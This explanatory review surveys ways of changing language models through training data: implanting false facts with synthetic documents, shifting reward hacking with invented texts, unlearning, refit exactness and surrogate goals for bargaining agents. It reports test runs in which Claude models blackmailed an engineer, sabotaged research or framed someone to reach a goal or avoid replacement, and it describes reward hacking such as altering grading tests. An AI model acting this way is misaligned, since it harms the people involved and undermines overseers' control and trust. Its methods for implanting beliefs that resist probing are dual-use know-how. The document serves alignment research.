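The filter helped one of the 62-billion-parameter models, which behaved erratically on the false sums without it and was close to perfect with it. The 8-billion-parameter model ended up agreeing with every false sum, with or without the filter. Wei and colleagues suspect that this model had passed many of the filter's questions by luck. When a question has two possible answers, half of all guesses pass, so the filter can't help a model that guesses most of the time.

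The test contained only false sums, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognise them even when no user had expressed an opinion. The training data includes true claims, which makes blanket disagreement unlikely, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. The experiment also used only one prompt format.

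The same design applies to the assistant. Its developer could write records in which some users are sure they know where Alexander is buried and others are unsure of well-established facts, such as the year of the Moon landing. If confident and hesitant users ask settled and unsettled questions equally often, the user's tone doesn't predict the right response. The settled questions should be ones the model can already answer, for the same reason that Wei and colleagues filtered their claims.

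### From an invented world to a training corpus

Demonstrations are less suitable when the model lacks a piece of knowledge. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared demonstrations with documents for teaching a model the contents of Claude's constitution, a text that sets out how Claude should think and behave. They wrote documents about the constitution, then turned each one into a chat record in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the chat records. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

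Kutasov and colleagues suggest an explanation: a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, so it is used to absorbing information in that form. If a chat record shows the assistant stating something unfamiliar, the model may instead learn that the assistant makes things up.

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented documents to change what it treats as true. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published a pipeline for this in April 2025, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) built on their work. One of the false facts in that paper was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

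The pipeline starts with a description of a world in which the fact is true. The description is several paragraphs long and covers background, supporting reasons and consequences. Slocum and colleagues use a full description rather than one sentence because a changed fact raises further questions, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. If the description didn't answer such questions, different documents might answer them differently.

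A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and generates specific ideas for each type. It writes the full documents, then criticises and revises them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the same approach. To vary the texts for each fact, they combined 18 document types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. This gave 1,296 possible combinations for a target of 500 documents per fact. An editing pass removed placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the true fact.

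The last step is fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the pretraining loss. They began every synthetic document with a short tag, which they excluded from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model kept bringing up the new fact in reply to unrelated questions.

They also tried training on paraphrases of the original description, but the facts carried over less well to new situations. They attribute the difference to the variety of the documents. Providing that variety took 40,000 texts for one fact, four times the size of the assistant's entire dataset.

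### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything, so Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, meaning how closely the model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in pretraining. "Belief" here is shorthand for this pattern of behaviour and internal activity, whether or not the model experiences anything.

They used 24 false facts of varying plausibility, divided into four classes.

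| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The main experiments compared three ways of implanting each fact in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. First, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. Second, they broke the description of the invented world into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit, which directly edits the model's weights to change what it associates with a subject. Third, they fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents.

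#### Generality

The first group of tests checked whether the model would use the fact when it wasn't asked about it directly. For the cake example, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Another was to answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, and a third was to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

Prompting and synthetic documents both did well here, except on egregious facts in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a fact but not a coherent picture of it. Another language model judged the answers, and Slocum and colleagues counted only those that clearly took a side.

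#### Robustness

The methods produced different results when tests challenged the false fact. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

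Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince Claude of it, citing details from the invented world. Letting a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. In one transcript, the model recalled that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Sutradhar and Roger found a similar contrast with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When they put a false fact in its prompt, the unmodified model sometimes went along with it but almost always named the prompt as the source. Models trained on documents about a single false fact stated it as their own knowledge and were more likely to maintain it after a user objected twice.

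#### Internal representations

A model may behave as if an implanted fact is true while still representing it internally as false. To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true from false general-knowledge statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The exceptions were mostly egregious falsehoods.

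In a stricter follow-up test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a single 8-billion-parameter model, then trained probes to find the falsehoods among these and 20 other facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on every event after the training data ended and on three of the five events before it, so a linear probe could not distinguish these from true facts.

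Models believed the egregious facts least on nearly every measure. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but named it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The assistant's developer can expect documents to work better for the claim that nobody knows what language the builders of Stonehenge spoke than for a claim that nobody knows the capital of France, because the first agrees with everything the model has read.

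### Documents that change conduct

The experiments on belief depth changed what a model treated as true. Hu and colleagues asked whether documents that discuss a model's behaviour, but contain no example of it, can change that behaviour. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by altering the test that grades its code instead of fixing the code.

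The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One set describes a fictional world in which Claude always exploits such loopholes when it can, and the other describes a world in which it never does and puts the user's intent first. Both sets used words about reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so mere exposure to the topic is unlikely to explain any difference between the results. The researchers trained pretrained models on 149.9 million tokens of the first set or 92.3 million of the second, going through each three times. The sets differ in size, but most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens or so.

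The main test used requests that could lead a model to cut corners, such as one for a persuasive review of a phone with known faults. A separate classifier judged whether the response cut corners and whether the model's written reasoning was about maximising reward. The table shows the results, in percent, for two of the more capable models.

| Model and measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
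|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The documents moved reward hacking in the expected direction in both models, but the increases were larger than the decreases. The starting rates were low, which left little room for them to fall. Some of the criteria were also vague enough for an honest response to meet them, so part of the remaining rate is probably noise. In another model in the series, the "always" documents did not increase reward hacking, and in a fourth, a small model that often went off task, the "never" documents did not reduce it.

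The "never" documents also raised reward-seeking reasoning, most clearly in XL. Hu and colleagues trace this to a claim in some of those documents that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The model learned the premise along with the conclusion. The assistant's developer should expect the same. If an invented article explains that the assistant admits ignorance because this earns it better ratings, the model may also learn to seek better ratings.

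In Haiku, the effects appeared in other tasks after a short round of training that rewarded only the format of answers. Political sycophancy rose after the "always" documents and fell after the "never" documents, so training on documents can also change this behaviour, which Wei and colleagues reduced with demonstrations. Attempts to overwrite the tests in coding problems stayed very rare, at 0.02% before document training, 0.09% after the "always" documents and 0.01% after the "never" documents.

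More realistic further training weakened these changes and removed nearly all of the increase in deception and test overwriting. After supervised training on Anthropic's usual mixture of conversations, the documents had no significant effect on sycophancy. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the effects, probably because it trains the model on its own responses rather than on responses from elsewhere. A developer who adds documents therefore needs to measure their effects again after all other training.

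### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues used both kinds of invented record to address a more serious problem. In test scenarios, some Claude models tried to reach a goal or avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of runs, averaged over the three scenarios.

To demonstrate the right action, the team generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which an assistant has a strong goal and could reach it unethically. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant acted ethically. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

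They then regenerated the responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The new responses made the same choices but discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma. The user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting round oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant takes no action and only helps the user think the problem through.

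| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Correct choices in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| Correct choices with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice records matched the best result with about 1/28 of the tokens. They also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, where practising the test gives a model no advantage. Anthropic used practice scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in unfamiliar situations. Training on close copies of a test can improve the score faster than the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

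Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The results fit that conclusion but don't isolate the effect of reasons, because responses written under an extra instruction may also differ from ordinary ones in length, care and tone. The advice dataset has the same problem. In the last step of its production, Claude rewrote each response to follow the constitution more closely. Leaving this step out raised the rate from about 1% to 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the advice itself, or both. The number of records is less likely to explain the gap between datasets, since a subset of the comparisons gave similar results with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

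These findings suggest training the assistant on specific responses, like the edited one about Alexander's tomb, rather than stock phrases. They also suggest adding records in which the assistant applies the same standard to someone else's work. For example, a student asks whether an essay may present a popular theory about the tomb as fact, and the assistant explains why it should not. This trains the model not to present unproven theories as fact, even though the assistant never says "nobody knows" itself.

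#### The constitution and the stories

The team also trained models on documents, mainly models that had not yet gone through safety training. Claude proposed about 100 types of document and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted texts for each subtype, and a fresh instance of Claude reviewed and rewrote them. Some of the documents discussed the constitution directly. Others were stories about an AI that behaves well, which did not involve blackmail or the other test scenarios.

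Training on more than 300 million tokens of such documents, followed by a small set of ordinary conversations, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A corpus with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut the rate of harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why the stories work. They wrote many of them to show a character with good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but any stories about a kind AI might have worked as well.

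These numbers can't be compared with the 22% and 1% for the demonstrations, because the document training started from models with a much higher rate of bad behaviour and used about 100 times as many tokens as the advice dataset. The document results do show that text about a character can change a model's actions in situations the text never mentions. The team thinks documents and demonstrations work best together.

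These effects survived reinforcement learning, unlike some of those in the reward-hacking experiment. The difference may depend on whether later training supported what the documents described. After training on their documents, Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents described. In the reward-hacking experiment, later training worked against the "always" documents, and their most harmful effects disappeared. The direction of later training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the "never" documents kept some of their effect on reward hacking after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training.

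One remaining weakness was that the trained models gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". They had learned to describe a character's views without fully adopting them in their own answers. The assistant's developer faces the same risk with the article about history lessons. To check for it, the developer could ask the refitted model how the assistant handles open questions, then ask it an open question and see whether the answer matches the description.

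### Whether training on falsehoods backfires

Synthetic documents often contain false statements. A model might detect this and either reject the statements or rely less on its training. Or it might accept them too readily and become somewhat worse at telling fact from invention.

There is some evidence that models can recognise invented records, but not that they usually do. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a warning about false training data only slightly weakened most implanted beliefs. But the stricter probes of the model's activations distinguished most implanted falsehoods from truths. Further analysis linked one of these probes to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected their style rather than disbelief. A more capable model could still use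 the same clue to identify which of its beliefs came from invented texts.

Researchers differ on whether larger models are easier or harder to convince of a false fact. Slocum and colleagues report that document training became more effective with model size and kept working when the model knew about the technique. Sutradhar and Roger think stronger models might be harder to convince, because they have firmer prior knowledge and are better at noticing conflicts with it. Both could be right, because Sutradhar and Roger were writing about a method that supplies the false fact in the prompt, where the conflict is easier to see. The largest model in either set of main experiments had 70 billion parameters, so these experiments provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

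The effect on related beliefs is harder to judge, because the tests for generality count it as success. A model that had learned the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Such changes are unavoidable if the model has integrated the law with its other beliefs, so one false statement can produce wrong answers on subjects that no document mentioned. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that shifts in opinion after training on liberal or conservative conversations were smaller on questions further from the training topics, but still influenced a separate task about gender bias.

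Sutradhar and Roger tested for more general damage. They asked models whether named things were real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for 24 real things with that for 24 fictional ones, including invented names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than the noise, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Mixing in ordinary web pages, as Slocum and colleagues did, might reduce the damage.

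Training on invented documents can also weaken a model's other abilities. Hu and colleagues found that their document-trained models wrote correct code less often and reached lower rewards in later training. They used far more text than most developers would, and both of their document sets did some harm, so the cause may be the amount of artificial text rather than its falsehood.

Losing the ability to tell what is real would be especially damaging for the assistant, because the developer wants a model that separates what people know from what they don't. But the developer has little need for false facts about the world. Kutasov and colleagues told Claude to leave out invented experts, dates and events, and to describe only what the constitution supports. The article about history lessons could follow the same rule by leaving out the teachers and describing only the habit. Its central claim,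 that the assistant admits when nobody knows, is false when the developer writes it but becomes true if the training works.

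## Three senses in which a data edit can be exact

A data intervention can be exact in three different senses. A developer can write it down completely, because it is only a list of changed texts, but that does not guarantee that it changes the model exactly as intended.

| Sense | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact specification | The difference between D and D′ states the intervention completely | The records leave part of the intended change unstated |
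| Exact refit | The new model is the one that training on D′ would have produced | Training on D′ produces a different model |
| Exact behaviour | The model does what the developer wanted, to a measured tolerance | The measured gap is larger than the tolerance |

Each claim can hold without the others. A developer could document every changed record and refit the model without error, yet get an assistant that answers "nobody knows" when asked the year of the Moon landing. A sentence in the prompt might produce the intended behaviour without any refit.

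### What the changed records leave open

A data edit can be exact in its specification. Suppose the developer rewrites only the record about Alexander's tomb. The old and new responses fully specify the edit, and anyone with the dataset, the base model and the training recipe can check, repeat or undo it. A direct edit to the weights is just as definite, but it is a list of changed numbers that nobody can interpret.

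The new record specifies one response to one prompt. If a novelist asks for a plausible site for the tomb, or a tourist asks which mosque the local guides point to, declining, guessing and answering with a caveat would be equally consistent with the record.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe the same gap in requests to make a model forget something. If a model should no longer state that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or films based on them. Yoon, Jun and No distinguish requests defined by a dataset, such as removing the influence of 400 particular records, from requests defined by a policy, such as refusing to help with bombs. With a policy, someone has to decide what it covers, such as whether the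 bomb policy extends to general chemistry.

The ambiguity remains even when researchers control every fact. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small models on an artificial world with up to 120,000 subjects, each with six attributes, so that they could check an edit against everything the model was supposed to know. In one version of this world, one attribute's value completely determines another's. An edit that changes only the determining attribute doesn't specify whether the dependent one should change too, so the experimenters have to decide that before scoring the result.

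The developer can narrow the gap by adding records for the novelist and the tourist, with suitable responses, but there will always be prompts that no record covers.

### Retraining as the standard

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove training data from a finished model. The field grew partly out of privacy laws that let people demand that their data be erased. It precisely defines an exact refit as one that produces a model equivalent to one trained without the removed data.

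Because training involves chance, it returns a random model. Write Θ(D′) for the model that training on D′ returns, and Θ′ for the model that some other procedure makes out of the one trained on D. In the definition that Yoon and colleagues adopt, the procedure is exact if

Law(Θ′) = Law(Θ(D′))

where Law means the probability distribution over possible models. An approximate version allows a distance of up to τ between the two distributions, measured either on the weights or on the models' behaviour. The definition concerns deletion, but the same equation makes sense when D′ contains rewritten or invented records.

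Fine-tuning the base model again on D′ satisfies the equation because the result is a draw from the distribution on the right-hand side. The survey *SoK* (2026) therefore treats retraining as the main exact method. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), calls retraining from scratch computationally infeasible in most cases. However, fine-tuning again on 10,000 records takes far less compute than pretraining, and some substitutes for retraining take less compute.

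Exact refitting compares the edited model with a retrained one, which may not behave as the developer wants. If the developer deletes the mosque record and refits, the assistant may still name the mosque because the base model read about it during pretraining. That outcome meets the standard of exact refitting but not that of exact behaviour. Conversely, Yoon and colleagues point out that a model can score perfectly on common tests of forgetting by refusing every question about a deleted topic, yet differ sharply from a retrained model, which might still give partly correct answers.

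An exact refit also gives no information about what the model learned in pretraining, because θ₀ is the same on both sides of the equation. This matters most when pretraining and fine-tuning share data. They did for Rosser and Lee's base model, so removing a record from the fine-tuning data did not guarantee that the model had never seen it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) concludes that cognitive biases originate in pretraining, though fine-tuning can shift them.

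### Restarting from a checkpoint

A refit can also start partway through a training run, from a saved copy of the model called a checkpoint. Resuming training requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. In common optimizers such as Adam, this state includes running averages of past gradients for every weight, which are used to set the size of the next step, so two models with equal weights but different averages will diverge as they train. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore restored the optimizer state before retraining on an edited batch, for 500 steps with a 1-billion-parameter model or 150 steps with a 7-billion-parameter one.

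As a control, the researchers retrained on the unedited batch. An exact refit would have reproduced the original checkpoint, but repeated runs gave different results even with the same starting state and the same data in the same order. They attribute this to noise from splitting the training across many GPUs.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs that share a sum may combine their parts in a different order each time, and thousands of later steps can enlarge the resulting differences.

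The effect on behaviour was noticeable. One experiment used multiple-choice questions that the original checkpoint had just learned to answer, so a perfect replay would have scored 100%. The reruns on unedited data averaged between 78.0% and 89.8%, depending on the model and question set, with standard deviations of up to 4.9 points across three runs. Newly learned answers are probably fragile, and more settled behaviour may vary less.

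Most of the edits still had effects much larger than this noise. Replacing the documents that a keyword search matched to the questions lowered the averages by 12.7 to 41.5 points. With a different search method, one drop was only 3.8 points, and the edited runs had a standard deviation of 2.8. Three runs are too few to be confident in an effect that small.

The same study shows how earlier training limits a refit. In a test on simple facts, such as the capital of France, the researchers replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. One possible reason is that earlier, unedited batches also mentioned the two together.

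### The same weights, bit for bit

Stricter control can remove the noise. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the records, the random seeds, the learning rates and the grouping of records into steps during a training run on one GPU with fixed software. To delete records, X replayed the run, replacing each deleted record with a dummy that had zero weight in the loss. When a random 5% of the records were deleted, the replay matched a separately executed run of the same deletion in all 2,775,208,960 of the model's parameters and in the optimizer's state.

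The dummies are necessary because "train on the remaining records" can produce different models. If a developer deletes one record and closes the gap, the later records move forward, which changes the groups. If the developer leaves the gap and averages the loss over a group of four, the three remaining records each count for 1/3 instead of 1/4. X therefore adds up the losses rather than averaging them.

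X compared these choices on a model with 160 million parameters. All the runs trained on the same retained records, but closing the gaps or dropping the deleted records from their groups always gave different weights from the replay with dummies. When 20 records near the start of training were deleted, the weights ended up about 3.2 apart in straight-line distance. Deleting 1,013 records scattered through the run also gave a distance of about 3.2, while deleting 203 records late in the run gave 0.3 or 1.9, depending on the method. The distance seems to depend more on how long the runs have to diverge than on how much data the developer deletes. It does not measure quality, and none of the models is more correct than the others.

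The replayed run and the run it matched shared most of their code, so comparing them would not reveal a bug common to both. X did not test training on several GPUs. The method works only if the developer kept the necessary records during the original run.

A perfect replay also does not guarantee a change in behaviour. X deleted 400 of 4,000 records about fictional authors from the training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and obtained exactly the right weights for that deletion. It then compared how strongly the models before and after the deletion favoured correct answers about those 400 records. The two sets of scores were nearly the same, with a largest gap of 0.015 between their cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate was very low, and X had not measured what the model knew before training, so the model may never have learned much from the 400 records.

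### How much one run differs from another

Few developers will try to reproduce a run bit for bit. Most will choose a seed, fine-tune once and measure the result, so the spread between runs matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an older study in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times and found that the starting weights and record order contributed comparable amounts of variation. It warns against assuming the same for large models.

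Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured how much a model's score can vary with the training seed. They used LoRA adapters to teach large models to reason in Greek and were disappointed by the accuracy scores. They spent weeks treating this as a problem with the training data and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration of a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning test. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured. For example, choosing 15,607 records for the quality of their reasoning had improved the score by only 0.5 points over choosing the same number at random.

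Other studies have repeated fine-tuning with different seeds on quite different tasks. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on trivia questions for two training recipes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measures how harmful a model's responses become after training on ordinary instructions, and the table shows its most extreme case. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained GPT-2 on text edited to strengthen the model's preference for one of two phrasings of a sentence.

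| Study | Runs | Measure | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, plain recipe | 3 | Accuracy | 52.0%, 52.2% |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, more complex recipe | 4 | Accuracy | 66.5%, 69.9% |
| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | 5 | Harmfulness score | 0.73, 0.82 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | Accuracy | 68.7%, 76.4% |
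| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | Median length of reasoning | 132 words, 152 words |
| *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* | 5 | Change in preference | 0.66, 0.84 |

The direction of a strong effect tends to stay the same when the seed changes, but its size varies. All five GPT-2 runs strengthened the intended preference, all five runs on text edited to weaken it weakened it, and the effect in the control runs stayed near zero. Every fine-tuned model in the safety study became more harmful than its base model. In the Greek study, all three models reasoned in Greek, as in their records. But the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, so the seed can also affect behaviours that look simple.

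A developer who wants to detect a small effect needs several runs on each dataset. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference, a standard formula for the number of runs on each dataset is

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With their σ of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 runs per dataset to detect an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2. Their estimate of σ is uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The developer also can't safely use it for another model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises measuring the local spread and disregarding any difference smaller than that.

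By this standard, the gains of 10 to 16 points that Luo and colleagues got from rewriting selected records rather than random ones look large compared with most of the ranges in the table, but the accuracy changes of less than a point don't. Luo and colleagues used only one record order, so their results don't show how the gains would change under another.

#### What one past response would have been

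Even a bit-exact refit does not determine how the new model would have answered a particular user. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) distinguish an intervention, which changes the model, from a counterfactual, which is what a given text would have been if the changed model had produced it. A model usually samples its tokens at random, so generating a counterfactual requires reusing the random draws behind the original text.

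Their method adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives the same probabilities as softmax. They then infer what noise could have produced the original text and reuse it with the changed model.

In the ten-record example, rewriting four mosque responses raised the best probability of "nobody knows" from 20% to 60%. If each response counts as one token, reusing the original random draws would give "nobody knows" to every user who already got it and to half of those who got the mosque, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Fresh draws would give it to 60% of both groups. Both procedures match the refitted model's probabilities, so the answer for one user depends on an assumption about how sampling works, which cannot be determined from the records.

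### Answering one threat as if it were another

Behaviour can be called exact only if its target is precise enough to show when the behaviour misses it. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, took such a target from bargaining theory. Suppose an AI agent makes decisions for a business owner, its principal. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the agent gives up a market. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the principal suffers.

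A surrogate goal gives the rival something harmless to threaten instead. The principal makes the agent care as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the hostile advertisements. The rival keeps the same chance of getting its way, but the principal loses nothing if the rival carries out the new threat. This works only if the agent treats the two threats alike. If the agent gave in less often to the threat to burn money, the rival would do better to threaten the advertisements, and if it gave in more often, the principal would make more concessions than before.

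The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of ScamCo's own money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

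In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the target trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt that told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. They used the models' responses to ordinary threats under this prompt as the target.

#### The records

The fine-tuning records pair each surrogate threat with responses to the ordinary threat from the same scenario. Other records protect behaviour that should stay the same.

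| Prompt | Response to learn |
|---|---|
| Surrogate threat | A response to the ordinary threat in that scenario |
| Ordinary threat | A response to that threat from before the intervention |
| Pointless threat | A response that does not give in |

Each response contains written reasoning followed by a decision, so a response in the ScamCo scenario could discuss rumours even though the prompt mentions only burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues thought this mismatch might confuse the model, but the approach worked surprisingly well.

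The target is a probability, so one correct response per prompt is not enough. If the original model gives in to an ordinary threat in 14 of 20 attempts, 70% of the records for the surrogate threat should show the model giving in. The loss is then lowest when the model gives in to the surrogate threat 70% of the time.

The researchers compared GPT-4's responses with those of the model they were training. They also tried GPT-4's responses to the surrogate threat itself, with surrogate goals explained in the prompt. The model's own responses worked better overall than GPT-4's responses to the ordinary threats.

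GPT-4 gave in at different rates from the original model, so its responses needed balancing. Suppose that for one scenario GPT-4 gave in N_g times and refused N_ng times, and that the original model gives in with probability p_g and refuses with probability p_ng = 1 − p_g. If GPT-4 gave in too often, the researchers keep every refusal and only k of the other responses. The share that gives in is then k / (k + N_ng). Setting this equal to p_g and solving for k gives

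k = p_g × N_ng / p_ng

rounded to the nearest whole number. The paper's footnote prints N_g where this derivation gives N_ng. The difference matters. If GPT-4 gave in 16 times out of 20 and the target is 20%, the derived formula keeps 0.2 × 4 / 0.8 = 1 response that gives in, alongside four refusals, which is 20%. The printed formula keeps 0.2 × 16 / 0.8 = 4, which is 50%. When the target is above 50%, the printed version asks for more responses than exist. The main text describes the aim correctly with an example of two responses that give in and eight that don't, so the footnote is probably a misprint. Responses from the model itself need no such correction, because they already have the right proportions.

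Balancing can leave few records. For example, if GPT-4 always gave in to a threat and the original model always refused to, none of GPT-4's responses for that scenario are usable.

#### Measuring the gap

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service in April 2024. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. They made only one pass over the training data because longer training led to overfitting. The model was already old when the paper appeared two years later, and the result may not hold for current models.

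For scenario s, let p_s be the original model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat and p′_s the changed model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat. The measure of exactness is the mean of (p′_s − p_s)² over the scenarios. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points, since √0.001 ≈ 0.032. But a single scenario can differ by much more, since with 32 scenarios the same value could come from 31 perfect matches and one difference of 18 points.

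The probabilities themselves are unknown, and 20 responses per scenario give only an estimate of each. Two identical models that give in half the time would rarely produce the same count. The expected squared difference between their sample rates is 2 × 0.25 / 20 = 0.025, which looks like a gap of 16 points where there is none. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of this sampling noise. For each scenario, with sample rates r and r′ from n responses each, the corrected estimate is equivalent to

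(r′ − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1) − r′(1 − r′)/(n − 1)

This estimate is right on average, but it can be negative when the two rates are close. A negative value means the test detected no gap, but it isn't evidence of a perfect match.

#### The prompt and the scaffold

The researchers compared fine-tuning with two methods that need no training. One was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt this one. The other was a scaffold, a program that calls a model several times and passes text between the calls:

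1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. The model responds to the rewritten scenario, or to the original text if it found no such threat.

Each call starts afresh, so the call that makes the decision includes neither the surrogate threat nor any mention of surrogate goals. If detection and translation were perfect, the responses would match the target by construction. Mistakes in those steps are the main source of error. For example, suppose the agent gives in to ordinary threats 60% of the time and never gives in to an untranslated threat to burn money. If it misses 5% of the threats to burn money, it gives in to 57% of them instead of 60%.

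| Test | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats match the target | Much worse | Best | Close second |
| Responses to ordinary threats stay the same | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Pointless threats do not gain influence | Varies by model | Generally good | Good |
| Shift in situations without threats | A little over 5% | About 9% | 1% to 5% |

The last row comes from 1,216 situations in which the agent could stop money from burning although nobody had made a threat. The surrogate goal should have no effect there, because the principal doesn't want the agent to spend time saving money when there is no threat. Fine-tuning came closest to the target behaviour but had a larger side effect than the scaffold. Both methods had little or no effect on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The figure for the prompt applies when the model writes out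 its reasoning. When it didn't, the shift exceeded 10%.

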